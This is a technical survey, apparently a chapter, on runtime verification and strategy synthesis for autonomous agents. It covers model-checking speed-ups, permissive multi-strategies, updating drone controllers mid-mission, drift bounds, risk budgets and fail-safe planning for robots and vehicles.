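A robot on a grid of 100 cells has 100 possible positions. Two robots have 10,000 combinations of positions, and three have a million. If each of the three also has a battery with ten charge levels, the total is a billion. If the property includes a step limit, Ujma adds a step counter to every state, so a limit of 50 steps makes the model 51 times as large.

An invocation, like the online shield, can avoid most of these combinations by starting from the present state, but it must still consider many of them if the horizon is long. With three options at every step, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten steps and almost 3.5 billion of twenty. The number of states grows more slowly because many sequences lead to the same state, but it can still grow very fast.

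In the stock-price game with ten stocks and three providers, doubling the retries from 15 to 30 raises the number of states from 364,033 to 2,707,138. This 7.4-fold increase is close to the eightfold increase one would expect if the game keeps a separate count for each provider.

### Rebuilding only the affected states

Before a model checker can solve a model, it has to turn the engineer's description into a list of states and transitions. In PRISM, the description consists of commands, each with a guard, a condition that determines which states the command applies in. PRISM begins at the starting state and tests every guard in every state it finds. When Ujma profiled this process on two models, evaluating the states took about half the time and storing them another quarter.

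If only a probability changes, the tool can keep all the states and recalculate the numbers on the arrows. Adding a stock changes the structure of the model, so Ujma developed an incremental method for such cases:

1. For each guard that contains the changed parameter, find the states in which the guard held before but no longer does, or holds now but did not before.
2. Explore again from these states, and add any new states that this turns up.
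3. Copy everything else from the old model, and delete the states that the system can no longer reach.

For example, if a robot moves through places numbered 0 to 3 and the engineer adds place 4, the tool only has to re-examine place 3, because the robot used to stop there and can now go on. Ujma proves that this produces the same model as building from scratch, so the guarantee is just as strong.

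In the largest test on the stock-price game, the portfolio grew from 2,500 stocks to 2,501. The method re-explored only 144 of the 1,200,097 existing states and added 480 new ones, but the average time to construct the two models fell only from 28.0 to 13.6 seconds.

The gain is modest partly because the average includes the first model, which the tool has to build in full. In the run that Ujma prints, the first model took 17.7 seconds and the second took 9.4, of which exploration took 0.009. Almost all the rest must have been spent on work that covers the whole model however little has changed, such as sorting the list of states.

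Even the halving may overstate the gain. If the standard method also needed about 17.7 seconds for the first model, its average of 28.0 means it took about 38 seconds for a second model of almost the same size. Ujma noticed a similar oddity in another case study and suspected that the standard tool was short of memory because it still held the first model. Comparing 9.4 seconds with 17.7 is probably fairer. The tool must then still solve the model, and the incremental method does not speed that up.

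### Exploring only the states that matter

Another of Ujma's methods avoids building most of the model at all. It adapts an algorithm from planning and machine learning, and computes the probability of reaching a goal. For every action in every state it keeps two numbers: a lower bound L and an upper bound U on that probability. At first the algorithm knows nothing, so L is 0 and U is 1 everywhere except at the goal, where both are 1, and at dead ends, where both are 0. It then repeats three steps:

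1. Simulate a path from the starting state to the goal or a dead end. In the agent's states, take the action with the highest U, and in the environment's states, the one with the lowest L.
2. Go back along the path and replace the bounds of each action with the averages of the bounds of its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Stop if the bounds at the starting state differ by less than a chosen margin.

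In Ujma's example, a robot can go south or east. Going south leads to a dead end with probability 0.8, so its value is at most 0.2, whatever happens otherwise. Going east has a value of exactly 0.5, even if a second robot blocks the way. The algorithm therefore stops after three paths, without visiting the place to the south.

The algorithm uses random simulated paths only to choose which part of the model to explore next. It computes the bounds from the probabilities in the model, so they are not statistical estimates. A state that it has never visited keeps the bounds 0 and 1, which are always correct, and averaging correct bounds gives correct bounds. The true value therefore lies between L and U at every moment, however little of the model the algorithm has explored.

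However, this protects the computed value, but not necessarily the strategy. Ujma's algorithm returns the action with the highest upper bound. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.5, while another leads to an unexplored room or a dead end with equal probability. Both have an upper bound of 0.5, but their lower bounds are 0.5 and 0. The bounds at the starting state agree, so the algorithm stops, and it may return the second action even if the goal cannot be reached from the room. An agent that needs a guarantee should choose by the lower bounds instead.

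Ujma tested three rules for choosing the next state of a simulated path, using the stock-price game with ten stocks and 25 retries:

| Method | Time | States visited |
|---|---|---|
| Standard solver | 741.4 s | 1,589,953 |
| Choose next states by their probabilities | 234.6 s | 1,998 |
| Take next states in turn | 13.0 s | 38,915 |
| Choose the next state with the widest gap between its bounds | 1.4 s | 13,010 |

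The rule that follows the probabilities visited the fewest states but was the slowest of the three. It kept returning to likely states whose values were already clear, but the bounds depended on unlikely ones. With 30 retries, the standard solver had not finished after 30 minutes, while the best rule took 1.5 seconds.

These results are for the probability of updating the whole portfolio. The method cannot yet minimise the expected time, which was the application's original objective. It also works well only when short paths are enough to settle the bounds. In a model of energy management, even the best rule could not handle paths of more than about 20 steps in a reasonable time. A simulated path can also go round a loop forever, so the algorithm merges the loop's states into one. This always works in an MDP, but in a stochastic game it works only if a single player controls the loop.

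### Reusing results and checking fewer options

Some controllers repeatedly check similar versions of the same model. For the underwater vehicle, Gerasimou tested three ways of reducing the number of checks over 2,000 invocations:

- caching, which stores each result with the measurements and requirement it belongs to;
- lookahead, which uses idle time to check models close to the current one;
- nearly optimal reconfiguration, which stops at the first setting that meets every requirement and scores well enough.

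The controller accepts a setting if its score is at least 90% of the way from the lowest score seen so far to the highest. If those scores are 1.5 and 5.5, the minimum is 5.1.

When the sensors' measurement rates varied by at most 2% in normal operation, the methods needed only 5.2% to 7.6% of the usual number of checks. When the rates varied by up to 10%, the size of the cache mattered much more:

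| Checks needed, compared with standard method | 10,000 stored results | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | 58.6% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Caching and lookahead | 58.6% | 30.1% | 17.6% |
| Caching and nearly optimal settings | 19–23% | 19–23% | 19–23% |

The figures for lookahead exclude the checks the vehicle runs while idle, so they measure its response time but not its total computation. Gerasimou puts the number of these extra checks after each invocation at no more than 40 × 2ⁿ × 30ⁿ for n sensors. The maximum is 8.64 million for three sensors and almost two trillion for six, so the vehicle runs as many as it has time for.

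Nearly optimal settings avoid the need for a large cache, but their cost is 28.3% higher than that of the best settings with three sensors and 34.2% higher with six. The gap can exceed 10% because the 90% rule allows a setting to be worse than the best by a tenth of the range of costs, which can be a large fraction of the best cost. If costs ran from 1 to 4, for instance, a setting with a cost of 1.3 would pass, although it is 30% above the best. The vehicle is less efficient but is still guaranteed to meet its requirements.

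*Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to choose which options to verify. The case study simulates a network of battery-powered sensors on a university campus, which has to deliver data reliably without using too much energy. The larger version has 37 sensors and 4,096 possible settings. The neural network predicts which settings will meet the requirements and ranks them by energy use, and a verifier then checks them in order until one passes. A wrong prediction can waste time or energy, but it cannot put an unchecked setting into use. But the verifier works by simulation, so its results are statistical estimates.

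Checking all 4,096 settings would have taken about 11 minutes. With the neural network, it took about 37 seconds, and the chosen settings used only 0.05% more energy. Most of that time went to checking a random 5% of the settings, which Weyns and colleagues do in every cycle to keep the neural network's predictions up to date. The verifier had to check only about 20 settings to find one that passed, which takes roughly three seconds. When time is short, a system could apply that setting first and do the random checks afterwards.

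### Starting before the need arises

Handover is sometimes the slowest stage. *Self-Adaptation*, a project page from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, explains that a system can change a parameter almost instantly, while other changes take time to complete. A system that ignores these delays cannot prefer the quicker of two changes, and if it also waits for a problem before reacting, it will always respond late.

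In *Proactive Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty*, Moreno, Cámara and colleagues (2015) have the system predict its environment and begin each change early enough to finish in time. Suppose the system predicts that a website will have too many visitors in five minutes, and a new server takes two minutes to start. The system then has three minutes to decide. Because predictions are uncertain, the model includes several ways the environment could develop, each with a probability. PRISM then synthesises the strategy with the highest expected score over a finite horizon. Acting early means the system will sometimes start a server for visitors who never come.

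In the original version, PRISM builds and solves a new MDP for every decision. The same researchers later moved the construction offline, so only the solving happens at runtime. They also developed a solution method, stochastic dynamic programming, that considers fewer states of the environment at each iteration. According to SEI, this made decisions ten times faster in their experiments. The method can also handle a limit on risk, for example by detecting as many objects as possible while surviving the mission with probability 0.95.

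This is a compromise between the offline and online positions. Like the precomputed formulas for Markov chains, it saves time by assuming that the engineers already know part of the model. Fresh predictions of the environment can still change the decision, but if the system gains a new kind of component, somebody has to repeat the offline work.

### Average times and deadlines

All these speed-ups are averages over many invocations or repeated runs, but a deadline applies to every invocation. The average can be low even when some invocations take far too long. If a cache answers 99 invocations in 10 milliseconds each and the hundredth needs a full two-second analysis, the average is about 30 milliseconds.

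The analysis also tends to be slowest at bad moments. Gerasimou's response times are averages over 100 invocations, so they don't show the slowest responses. After a sudden sensor failure, caching and lookahead must return to the full analysis, just when the vehicle may most need a quick answer. In the sensor network of Weyns and colleagues, the search takes longest when no setting meets the requirements, because the verifier has to check every setting the neural network recommended. The network recommended about 450 settings on average, so such a search would take more than a minute instead of three seconds. The system uses its fallback setting only after this search ends.

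Engineers can guarantee a response time more easily if they fix the amount of work in advance. Looking up an action in a finished table, evaluating a stored formula and searching the small robot's tree of 15 states all take a predictable number of operations. For larger models, engineers can use an anytime algorithm, which has a usable result whenever it has to stop and improves that result if given more time.

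Ujma's bounds let an agent stop computing before it has found the best strategy. Suppose it must reach the goal with probability at least 0.94. Once L at the starting state reaches 0.94, the agent can stop and follow the strategy given by the lower bounds, even if a better one exists. If U falls below 0.94, no strategy can meet the requirement, and the agent can stop looking. If L is 0.91 and U is 0.97 when time runs out, the agent doesn't know whether the requirement can be met, but it has a strategy that succeeds with probability at least 0.91. It can compare that strategy with its other options.

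Ujma's method for computing strategies that permit several actions also works in this way. An optimisation solver finds a series of strategies, each of which satisfies the property and permits more than the last. After 300 seconds, it returns the best one so far. This limit does not cover the time spent preparing the problem, which took more than six seconds in Ujma's example, while the solver needed only about two. The solver may also reach the limit without finding any strategy.

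An agent therefore needs something safe to do when there is no answer. The underwater vehicle sets its speed to zero after ten seconds, and the needle can usually pause in the tissue. But designers have to prove that waiting stays safe for as long as the computation and handover may last. A ship drifts when its engine stops, and a robot that is safe in a corridor now may be in the way of a trolley three seconds later. If the agent keeps moving instead, the model must start from where the agent will be when the new strategy takes over.

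The solver must also finish early enough to leave time for a safe alternative. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second detects an obstacle 150 metres ahead and needs 75 metres to stop. It would reach the obstacle in five seconds, but it must start braking after 2.5 seconds if it has no verified way round by then. A solver that can take up to four seconds would be too slow for this car, even though its answer would arrive before the collision.

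## Putting a strategy into effect and what happens when the environment then changes

Even an answer that arrives in time may not stay usable for long. A single action, such as "turn left", is usable only until the agent has carried it out, and a path is usable only until something unexpected happens. A full strategy stays usable longest because it covers every outcome in the model.

Having a full strategy matters most when the solver isn't on board. In *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021) synthesised full strategies for small drones on a laptop on the ground, then sent them to an onboard computer. Between updates, the drone could fly its mission without contact with the ground. If the laptop had sent one action at a time, every break in the connection would have left the drone without instructions.

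However, an ordinary strategy specifies only one action per state, and that action may be unavailable. This often happened to StockPriceViewer. When the provider its strategy specified went offline, the application stopped updating prices until the provider came back.

### Strategies that leave several actions open

The remedy is permissive synthesis, which Ujma developed with others. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) describes it in full. The method produces a multi-strategy, which gives a set of allowed actions for each decision state. A multi-strategy is sound if the property holds whichever allowed actions the agent picks and whatever the environment does.

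Before anybody stacked boxes, the corridor and the door at the junction both met the requirement of 0.94, so a multi-strategy could allow both. If the robot then sees that the door is locked, it can immediately take the corridor and still meet the requirement. But if boxes appear in the corridor, the multi-strategy still allows the corridor even though that route no longer meets the requirement. A multi-strategy therefore helps when the agent can see that an action is unavailable, but not when an allowed action has become worse without the agent noticing.

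The actions allowed in one state affect which actions can be allowed in others. In the earlier example, the agent chooses four times between a harmless action A and an action B with a 0.1 risk of disaster. Its shield allows B every time, so the total risk could far exceed the limit of 0.1. A sound multi-strategy must keep the risk within the limit for every combination of allowed choices, so it can allow B at only one of the four decisions. Allowing B at two would already give a risk of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

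The designer assigns a penalty to blocking each action in each state, and the synthesiser looks for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. If B is most useful at the third decision, the designer sets the highest penalty for blocking it there, and the multi-strategy blocks it at the other three. Static penalties add up over all states. Dynamic penalties also take into account how often the agent may reach each state, so blocking an action in a room the robot hardly ever enters adds little to the total.

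Dräger and colleagues describe a robot that moves between four places while a second robot may get in its way. The first robot has to reach its destination in at most five moves on average. One route takes 3.5 moves on average in the worst case and another takes five, so the multi-strategy allows both. It blocks only going north from one of the places, which could raise the average to about 15. If the limit were 16 moves, the multi-strategy could allow every action.

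A randomised multi-strategy can instead allow the robot to go north on a random 30% of its visits to that place, which still keeps the average within five moves and lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.7. With static penalties, however, randomisation can mean that there is no best multi-strategy. Suppose an agent can wait or go, and must go eventually. Blocking "wait" with a probability of one in a million at each moment ensures this with probability 1. Any lower blocking probability above zero also works and is more permissive, but never blocking "wait" doesn't ensure that the agent goes.

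Permissive synthesis is also harder than ordinary synthesis. Dräger and colleagues prove that it is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly.

Ujma tested a multi-strategy in the five-minute trial on a phone. The application updated a portfolio of ten stocks every five seconds, and every 30 seconds the provider in use failed for ten seconds. With the multi-strategy, the application then switched to the provider that answered in 200 milliseconds. The ordinary strategy included no alternative provider, so Ujma had the application pick a replacement at random. Sixty updates took 88.03 seconds with the multi-strategy, 21% less than the 111.13 seconds they took with the ordinary strategy.

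Random choice is a weak baseline. The three possible replacements answered in 200, 600 and 700 milliseconds, so a random pick took 500 on average. A simple rule to use the next-fastest provider would have chosen the same replacement as the multi-strategy, without any synthesis. The requirement was also very loose. According to the settings Ujma prints, the expected time for 60 stocks had to be at most 66 seconds, but even the slowest provider needs only about 42, so every provider met the requirement, even when chosen at random. The application saved time because it preferred fast providers. The trial would have tested the guarantee better if some replacements had broken the requirement.

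### Replacing a strategy while it runs

If no allowed action is left, or if the requirement itself changes, the agent needs a new strategy while still carrying out the old one. The new strategy may need the old one's memory. Saur, Guha and colleagues (2015), in *Morpheus*, describe this problem in programs that control computer networks. Such a program may keep a list of machines that the firewall has blocked. If an operator stops the program and starts a new version, the list can be lost, and traffic from those machines gets through. The operator could record past events and replay them to the new version, but this uses a lot of resources and can produce the wrong memory, especially if the update changes what the program is meant to do. Saur and colleagues instead have the programmer write a function that computes the new version's memory from the old one's.

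In *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020), Nahabedian and colleagues have the synthesiser handle the transition as well as the new behaviour. Zudaire and colleagues extended this method to drone missions with recurring goals, such as patrols. Nobody knows where the drone will be when the synthesis ends, so the synthesiser also computes a function that assigns a starting state in the new controller to every state the old one could be in. The handover consists of four events:

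- **Swap:** the new controller takes over from the old one.
- **Stop old:** the old requirements no longer apply.
- **Start new:** the new requirements apply from now on.
- **Reconfigure:** the drone loads any new software or map.

The swap can come at any moment. The new controller then determines when the other three steps happen, and the synthesiser has to prove that they all eventually do. The designer can add a transition requirement, and the standard one is that the old requirements must stay in force until the new ones start.

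In one example, a drone carries packages between places A, B and C and must never fly empty. While it is flying to C with two packages, the operators change the delivery rules. The same new controller works whether its synthesis ends before or after the drone reaches C. In the first case, it takes over with the two packages still on board, and in the second, the drone has already unloaded them and picked up a third.

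Sometimes the controller has to delay the change. Suppose the new rules also forbid carrying three packages at once. The drone can't unload its two packages at C under these rules, and picking up the third would break the limit. The controller therefore follows the old rules until the drone has unloaded the two packages and picked up the third, then switches to the new rules.

The old strategy may also leave obligations unfinished, such as "deliver every package that becomes available". Zudaire and colleagues drop these at the swap unless the designer adds a transition requirement to keep them. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) instead requires the new implementation to fulfil whatever the old one left unfinished. In the worst case, this takes no more computation than ordinary synthesis from temporal logic, which is already doubly exponential. Neither rule suits every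 case, because a drone should normally deliver a package already on board but has no reason to finish patrolling an area that nobody wants watched any more.

In another example, the old and new requirements contradict each other. A drone patrols the left half of an area while the right half is a no-fly zone. The operators then want to swap the two halves. Wherever the drone flies, it breaks either the old no-fly rule or the new one, so no solution exists under the standard transition requirement. Without any transition requirement, a solution exists, but the drone may do anything between stopping the old mission and starting the new one. Zudaire and colleagues therefore let it break both rules for a while, but only along the bottom edge of the area.

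They also flew a real drone through a similar change. The drone stopped following the old rules while it was inside the new no-fly zone and started following the new rules only when it left. Although the update was verified, neither of the changing no-fly zones was in force during that interval, and the drone only had to avoid two fixed obstacles. The safety of such a transition depends on the requirement the designer writes for it.

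| Change of mission | Flight | Locations in original mission | Original synthesis | Update synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol new areas, with a new no-fly zone | real | 163 | 0.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Survey half the area because the battery drains too fast | simulated | 1,251 | 0.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Inspect a suspected fire instead of keeping a lookout | simulated | 1,834 | 0.3 s | 36.8 s |
| Search for red objects instead of patrolling | real | 48 | 0.4 s | 15 s |

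Synthesising the updates took about 4 to 120 times as long as synthesising the original missions. These delays did no harm because the drone could safely continue its old mission in the meantime, but 36.8 seconds would have been a long wait if that mission had become dangerous.

The fire inspection also shows how literally a synthesised controller follows its requirements. The swap came while the drone was flying to its next location. The controller stopped the old mission at once but could not start the new one until the drone arrived. Before loading the new software, it made the drone turn slowly through a full circle, which served no purpose but was not ruled out by any requirement.

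### Adding a goal to those the agent already has

The drones' operators replaced one mission with another, but often an agent gets a new goal and has to keep the old one. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for tasks that come to an end. LTLf is linear temporal logic for finite runs, so a goal such as "fetch the key from reception, then open the archive" counts as achieved once the agent has done both.

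Suppose the robot already has the key when somebody asks it to deliver a letter as well. If the system synthesised a strategy for both goals from scratch, the robot would go back to reception for the key. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore evaluate the original goal from the start of the run and the new goal from the moment it arrives. They prove that if the robot switches from the old strategy to the new one at that moment, it is still guaranteed to achieve the original goal.

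Their method turns each goal into an automaton, a small machine that reads events and tracks how much of the goal remains. When a new goal arrives, the agent does the following:

1. It builds an automaton for the new goal.
2. It combines this with the stored automata of the earlier goals, each in its current state.
3. It solves the resulting game against the environment.

Building automata is usually the slowest part, so storing them saves a lot of time. De Giacomo and colleagues compared this method with one that rewrites each goal into a formula for what remains and then builds all the automata again. Given up to an hour per problem, the method with stored automata added 892 of 1,230 goals, and the rewriting method added 692. Adding a goal with stored automata took between 4 and 42 seconds on average, depending on the problem. Adding goals became harder as the environment grew. In a problem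 where an agent drives between places and sometimes gets a flat tyre, the method with stored automata added all 30 goals when there was one place but only 12 when there were ten.

If the game has no winning strategy from the current state, no strategy can guarantee all the goals together, and the algorithm reports this before the agent gives up its old strategy. Whether goals are compatible can depend on when a new one is added. For example, if a robot must never return to the loading bay after leaving it, the goal of collecting a parcel there can be added only while the robot is still inside.

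The algorithm detects such conflicts but doesn't resolve them. The agent could look for the largest set of goals it can achieve together, but ten goals have 1,023 possible combinations. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest ranking the goals by priority instead. The agent can then go down the list and keep each goal compatible with those it has already kept, which takes at most one synthesis per goal. As with the mine pump, somebody has to decide the priorities beforehand.

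### What the guarantee covers after a change

De Giacomo and colleagues leave changes in the environment's behaviour to future work. These changes can happen at any time after a handover, and their effect on the guarantee depends on how the model treats them.

| Kind of change | Example at the junction | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A choice the model gave the environment | the caretaker locks the door, in a game that allows this | all of it |
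| Drift within the model's bounds | the door's success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.944, and the strategy allowed for 0.943 | all of it |
| Small drift outside the model | each corridor segment falls from 0.98 to 0.975 | most of it, for a short horizon |
| A change of structure | trolleys start entering the corridor through a new doorway | possibly nothing |

If the environment makes a move that the model allows, the strategy already has a response and the proof covers it. The same is true of chance events. The robot getting stuck in the corridor doesn't refute the guarantee of 0.9604, which allowed for failure in about 4% of trips. But a model with many hostile moves may support only a weak guarantee, or none.

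A robust strategy, computed for the worst probabilities within given bounds, keeps its guarantee as long as the true probabilities stay within those bounds. The probabilities may even change during the run, because the calculation takes the worst case separately at every step. Some of the caution that seemed excessive earlier is therefore useful. With a stack of boxes in one of the two segments, the interval model guaranteed only a 0.81 chance of success, against 0.882 for a model that lists the two possible arrangements. The higher figure assumes that the boxes stay where they are. If somebody moves them from the first segment to the second just after the robot has passed, the robot meets them twice and its chance of success is 0.81.

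### Small drift that the model left out

When probabilities drift outside the model, a method called coupling can still bound the effect. Fixing the agent's strategy turns both the old model and the changed world into random processes without choices. If the environment also has choices, those are fixed too, and the argument works for each way of fixing them. The argument assumes that in every state, the probability of any set of next states differs between the two processes by at most ε.

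Now imagine running both processes side by side from the same state. There is a way to draw the two next states together so that each has the right probabilities and they are equal with probability at least 1 − ε. If they are equal, the next step can use the same method. After k steps, the two runs are therefore still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. An event that depends only on these k steps, such as reaching the goal in time, can turn out differently only if the runs have separated. Its probability therefore differs between the old model and the changed world by at most

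1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For small values this is roughly k × ε, so the possible error at first grows in proportion to the number of steps.

| Drift per step, ε | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.395 | 0.634 |

The corridor takes only two steps. If each segment's success rate falls by 0.005, the overall success probability falls by at most 1 − 0.995², or just under 0.01, so it remains at least 0.950. The exact value is 0.975², or about 0.951. The original success probability was 0.0204 above the requirement, so the bound shows that the corridor still meets the requirement if each segment's rate falls by up to about 0.010.

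A route with the same margin but 50 steps would tolerate a drift of only about 0.0004 per step. Estimating a success rate near 0.98 that precisely takes roughly 470,000 observations, so the system would be unlikely to find out whether the drift was small enough. Over an unlimited horizon, the bound rises to 1 and is useless. The actual error can also reach 1. If a robot's collision probability is zero in the model but 0.0001 at every step in reality, a robot that never stops will eventually collide.

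The bound is often too pessimistic because it assumes failure as soon as the two runs diverge. A robot that ends up a metre to the left of where the model predicted may still reach its goal, but showing this would require a new invocation to analyse the changed model.

### New doorways and new maps

The effect of a structural change depends on what can use the new structure. If a new doorway only gives the robot another route, the old proof still holds, but the robot ignores what may be a better route. If somebody walls up a door that the robot was going to use, a multi-strategy may offer another action. But if trolleys can now enter the corridor through the new doorway, the robot may reach situations that the model doesn't contain, and its strategy has no action for them. The coupling bound still applies in principle, with ε as the probability of meeting a trolley at each step, but usually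 nobody knows that probability yet.

Weyns and colleagues require a system to update the evidence for its safety before it does anything that the earlier evidence didn't cover. The robot would therefore have to stay out of the corridor until its model includes the trolleys, which it can't do if it is already inside.

When the operators know about a structural change in advance, the synthesiser can plan the transition. In an example from Zudaire and colleagues, a delivery drone has to serve a place outside its old map and carry unusually shaped packages that require new gripper software. The drone may load the new map only at a location that both maps contain. One cell of the old map corresponds to two smaller cells in the new one. If the drone switches there, it could be in either smaller cell, so the new controller needs a plan for both.

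### When the boxes appear behind the robot's decision

Suppose the robot has just crossed the first segment of the corridor when somebody stacks boxes in the second. As before, it can go on, with a 0.90 chance of success, or turn back to the door, with a chance of 0.931. A new invocation makes it turn back, but 0.931 is still below the required 0.94. Choosing the door at the junction would have given 0.95. The robot has lost 0.019 because it learned about the boxes one segment too late, so even a faster solver could not recover the difference.

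The result would be different if the original model had included the boxes. Suppose they appear with probability q while the robot is in the first segment, and the robot can see them when it gets to the end. The strategy for the corridor then includes turning back if necessary, and its success probability is

0.98 × ((1 − q) × 0.98 + q × 0.931) ≈ 0.9604 − 0.048q

The corridor is better than the door if q is below about 0.22. For higher values, synthesis picks the door, so the robot starts out with a guarantee of at least 0.95 whatever q is. If q is 0.1, the robot takes the corridor, with a guarantee of about 0.956. On one trip in ten, it will find boxes ahead and have to turn back, with a 0.931 chance of success. But this time the guarantee still holds, because the calculation at the junction already included those trips.

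## What holds over many invocations: accumulated risk, fallbacks and progress

The guarantee at the junction covers a single trip, so a system can verify every decision correctly and still miss a requirement that covers the whole day. If the robot makes 20 trips a day, and each succeeds with probability 0.956 regardless of what happened on the others, it completes all of them on only about 41% of days.

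### Risk that adds up

The same arithmetic applies to the decisions within one run. Suppose invocations limit the conditional risk of each decision (the probability that it leads to a failure if nothing has failed before it) to 0.01. The chance of getting through n decisions without a failure is then at least 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 100 decisions. An agent that takes the full risk every time has exactly this chance, so the limit can't guarantee more. To guarantee 0.95 over 100 decisions, the limit would have to be about 0.0005. Pek (2020) similarly notes in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* that a collision risk of 0.01% per kilometre can mean one collision every 10,000 kilometres.

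Replanning more often can weaken the guarantee. Suppose each invocation returns a strategy with a risk of at most 0.01 over the next ten steps. An agent that follows each strategy for all ten steps needs ten invocations for 100 steps, so it survives with probability at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If it replans at every step, it carries out only the first step of each strategy, but that step may carry the strategy's whole risk. The agent may then face a risk of 0.01 at each of the 100 steps, so the guarantee falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

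The repair is a risk budget for the whole mission, which each invocation inherits from the last one. If the agent is in state s with budget b(s), it may take action a only if it can assign every possible next state s′ a budget b(s′) such that

Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · b(s′) ≤ b(s)

A failed state has a budget of 1, and every other state must get a budget of at least the lowest risk any strategy can achieve from there. The average budget therefore never rises, and since every failed run ends with a budget of 1, the probability of failure can't exceed the starting budget.

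Suppose the risk budget for a mission is 0.05 and the agent takes an action with a risk of 0.02. If it survives, it has (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 left, or about 0.031. Another action with a risk of 0.03 uses nearly all of that, and the agent must then avoid almost all risk until the mission ends. A limit of 0.01 per decision would have blocked both actions, but it would have allowed 100 actions with a risk of 0.01 each, which together carry a risk of about 0.63.

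A budget can also permit a very large risk in a rare situation. If a robot finds its way blocked on one trip in ten, a budget of 0.05 lets it take a 50% risk on those trips, provided that the others are safe. The average risk is still 5%, but a person in the robot's way on a blocked trip faces a much higher one. Designers who care about such cases can also limit the risk of each decision.

If the environment changes during the mission, the remaining risk budget may no longer be enough. The requirement of 0.94 at the junction leaves a budget of 0.06, and about 0.041 of that remains after the robot crosses the first corridor segment. If boxes then appear ahead, even the least risky strategy, turning back to the door, has a risk of 0.069. The system can then only report that it will exceed the budget and choose that strategy.

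If every strategy carries at least some minimum risk each day, an agent that works indefinitely will eventually use up any fixed risk budget. Its designers can instead limit the rate of failures, or look for actions that carry no risk in the model.

### Plans that end in a trap

Risk doesn't accumulate over many decisions if each one is free of risk. To find such decisions, engineers require the plan to be safe whatever others do, as in a game against an opponent. But an invocation that looks only a few seconds ahead can still lead the agent into a trap, as when ghosts surround the player in PAC-MAN.

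A car is travelling at 15 metres per second on a road with no room to swerve. Its brakes respond after 0.3 seconds and then slow it by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 32.6 metres to stop. A wall stands 35 metres ahead, and the planner checks for collisions two seconds ahead. The car covers 30 metres in that time, so the planner finds no collision and approves driving on without slowing. After 2.4 metres, or about 0.16 seconds, the car can no longer avoid the wall.

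A longer horizon only delays this problem. The solution is to restrict where a plan may end. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff call a state invariably safe if the vehicle can avoid collisions forever from that state. The system accepts a new plan only if the plan ends in such a state or the vehicle can leave the plan in time to reach one. If no new plan qualifies, the vehicle follows the most recently verified fallback.

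Computing all invariably safe states is difficult, but a vehicle needs only some of them. One kind of safe state keeps enough distance to brake behind the vehicle in front. If that vehicle can brake at least as hard as the one following it, the required distance is

v² / (2a) − v_b² / (2a_b) + vδ

where v is the speed of the following car, a its braking deceleration and δ its reaction time, and v_b and a_b are the speed and deceleration of the vehicle in front. At 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) for both, with decelerations of 4 and 5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the distance is 9 metres.

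The car needs 28.3 metres to brake behind a stationary obstacle, but it may be able to swerve into a free lane instead. If the lane is 3.5 metres to the side and the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, swerving takes about 1.24 seconds and needs 17.2 metres. Pek and Althoff count a state as safe if the car keeps either distance. This test may miss some safe states, but it never includes an unsafe one as long as their assumptions about traffic hold.

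### Why safety then persists

Suppose the agent always has one complete plan in memory. The plan begins with a stretch of the course the agent prefers and continues with a fallback that leads to an invariably safe state. The agent replaces it only if an invocation verifies a new plan of the same kind, in time for the handover and against everything that others could do. The proof that the agent stays safe is by induction, and Pek gives it in full:

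- **Start.** The agent is standing in a safe place, and its stored plan is to stay there.
- **Step.** Assume that the plan in memory during cycle k is safe for all future time. If the invocation verifies a new plan in time, the agent switches to it, and the new plan is also safe for all future time. If the invocation finds no plan, finishes late or crashes, the agent continues with the old one. In both cases, the plan it follows in cycle k + 1 is safe for all future time.

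The old plan remains valid because its proof covered every permitted behaviour of the other agents, including whatever they have done since. In the example with the wall, this rule would have rejected driving on for two seconds. The car could follow that plan for at most the first 2.4 metres, and only with a braking manoeuvre already in memory.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- the other agents stay within the predicted set;
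- the sensors detect everything relevant, with errors no larger than the model allows;
- the agent can follow the stored plan accurately enough;
- the memory and the controller that carries out the fallback still work when the planner fails;
- the checker never approves an unsafe plan.

The agent can therefore tolerate a late answer or none, but not a wrong one, so Weyns and colleagues want engineers to certify any model checker that supplies evidence at runtime. The fallback must also be free of risk within the model. If it fails once in a thousand uses, the agent needs a limit on how often it can use the fallback.

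### Simplex and model predictive shielding

The idea of a verified fallback is older than automated cars. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the system, with a simpler base controller as a backup. Engineers prove that the base controller can keep the system safe from any state in a certain region. A switching rule gives the base controller control when the advanced controller would otherwise take the system out of that region. The advanced controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof covers only the base controller and the switching rule.

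For a complex system, computing the whole region in advance may be too hard. Model predictive shielding, which *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes as a form of the same architecture, instead checks one state at a time at runtime. Before the agent carries out an action, the system predicts the next state and tests whether a known safe policy could get from there to an invariably safe state within k steps. The agent goes ahead if the test passes; otherwise the safe policy takes over.

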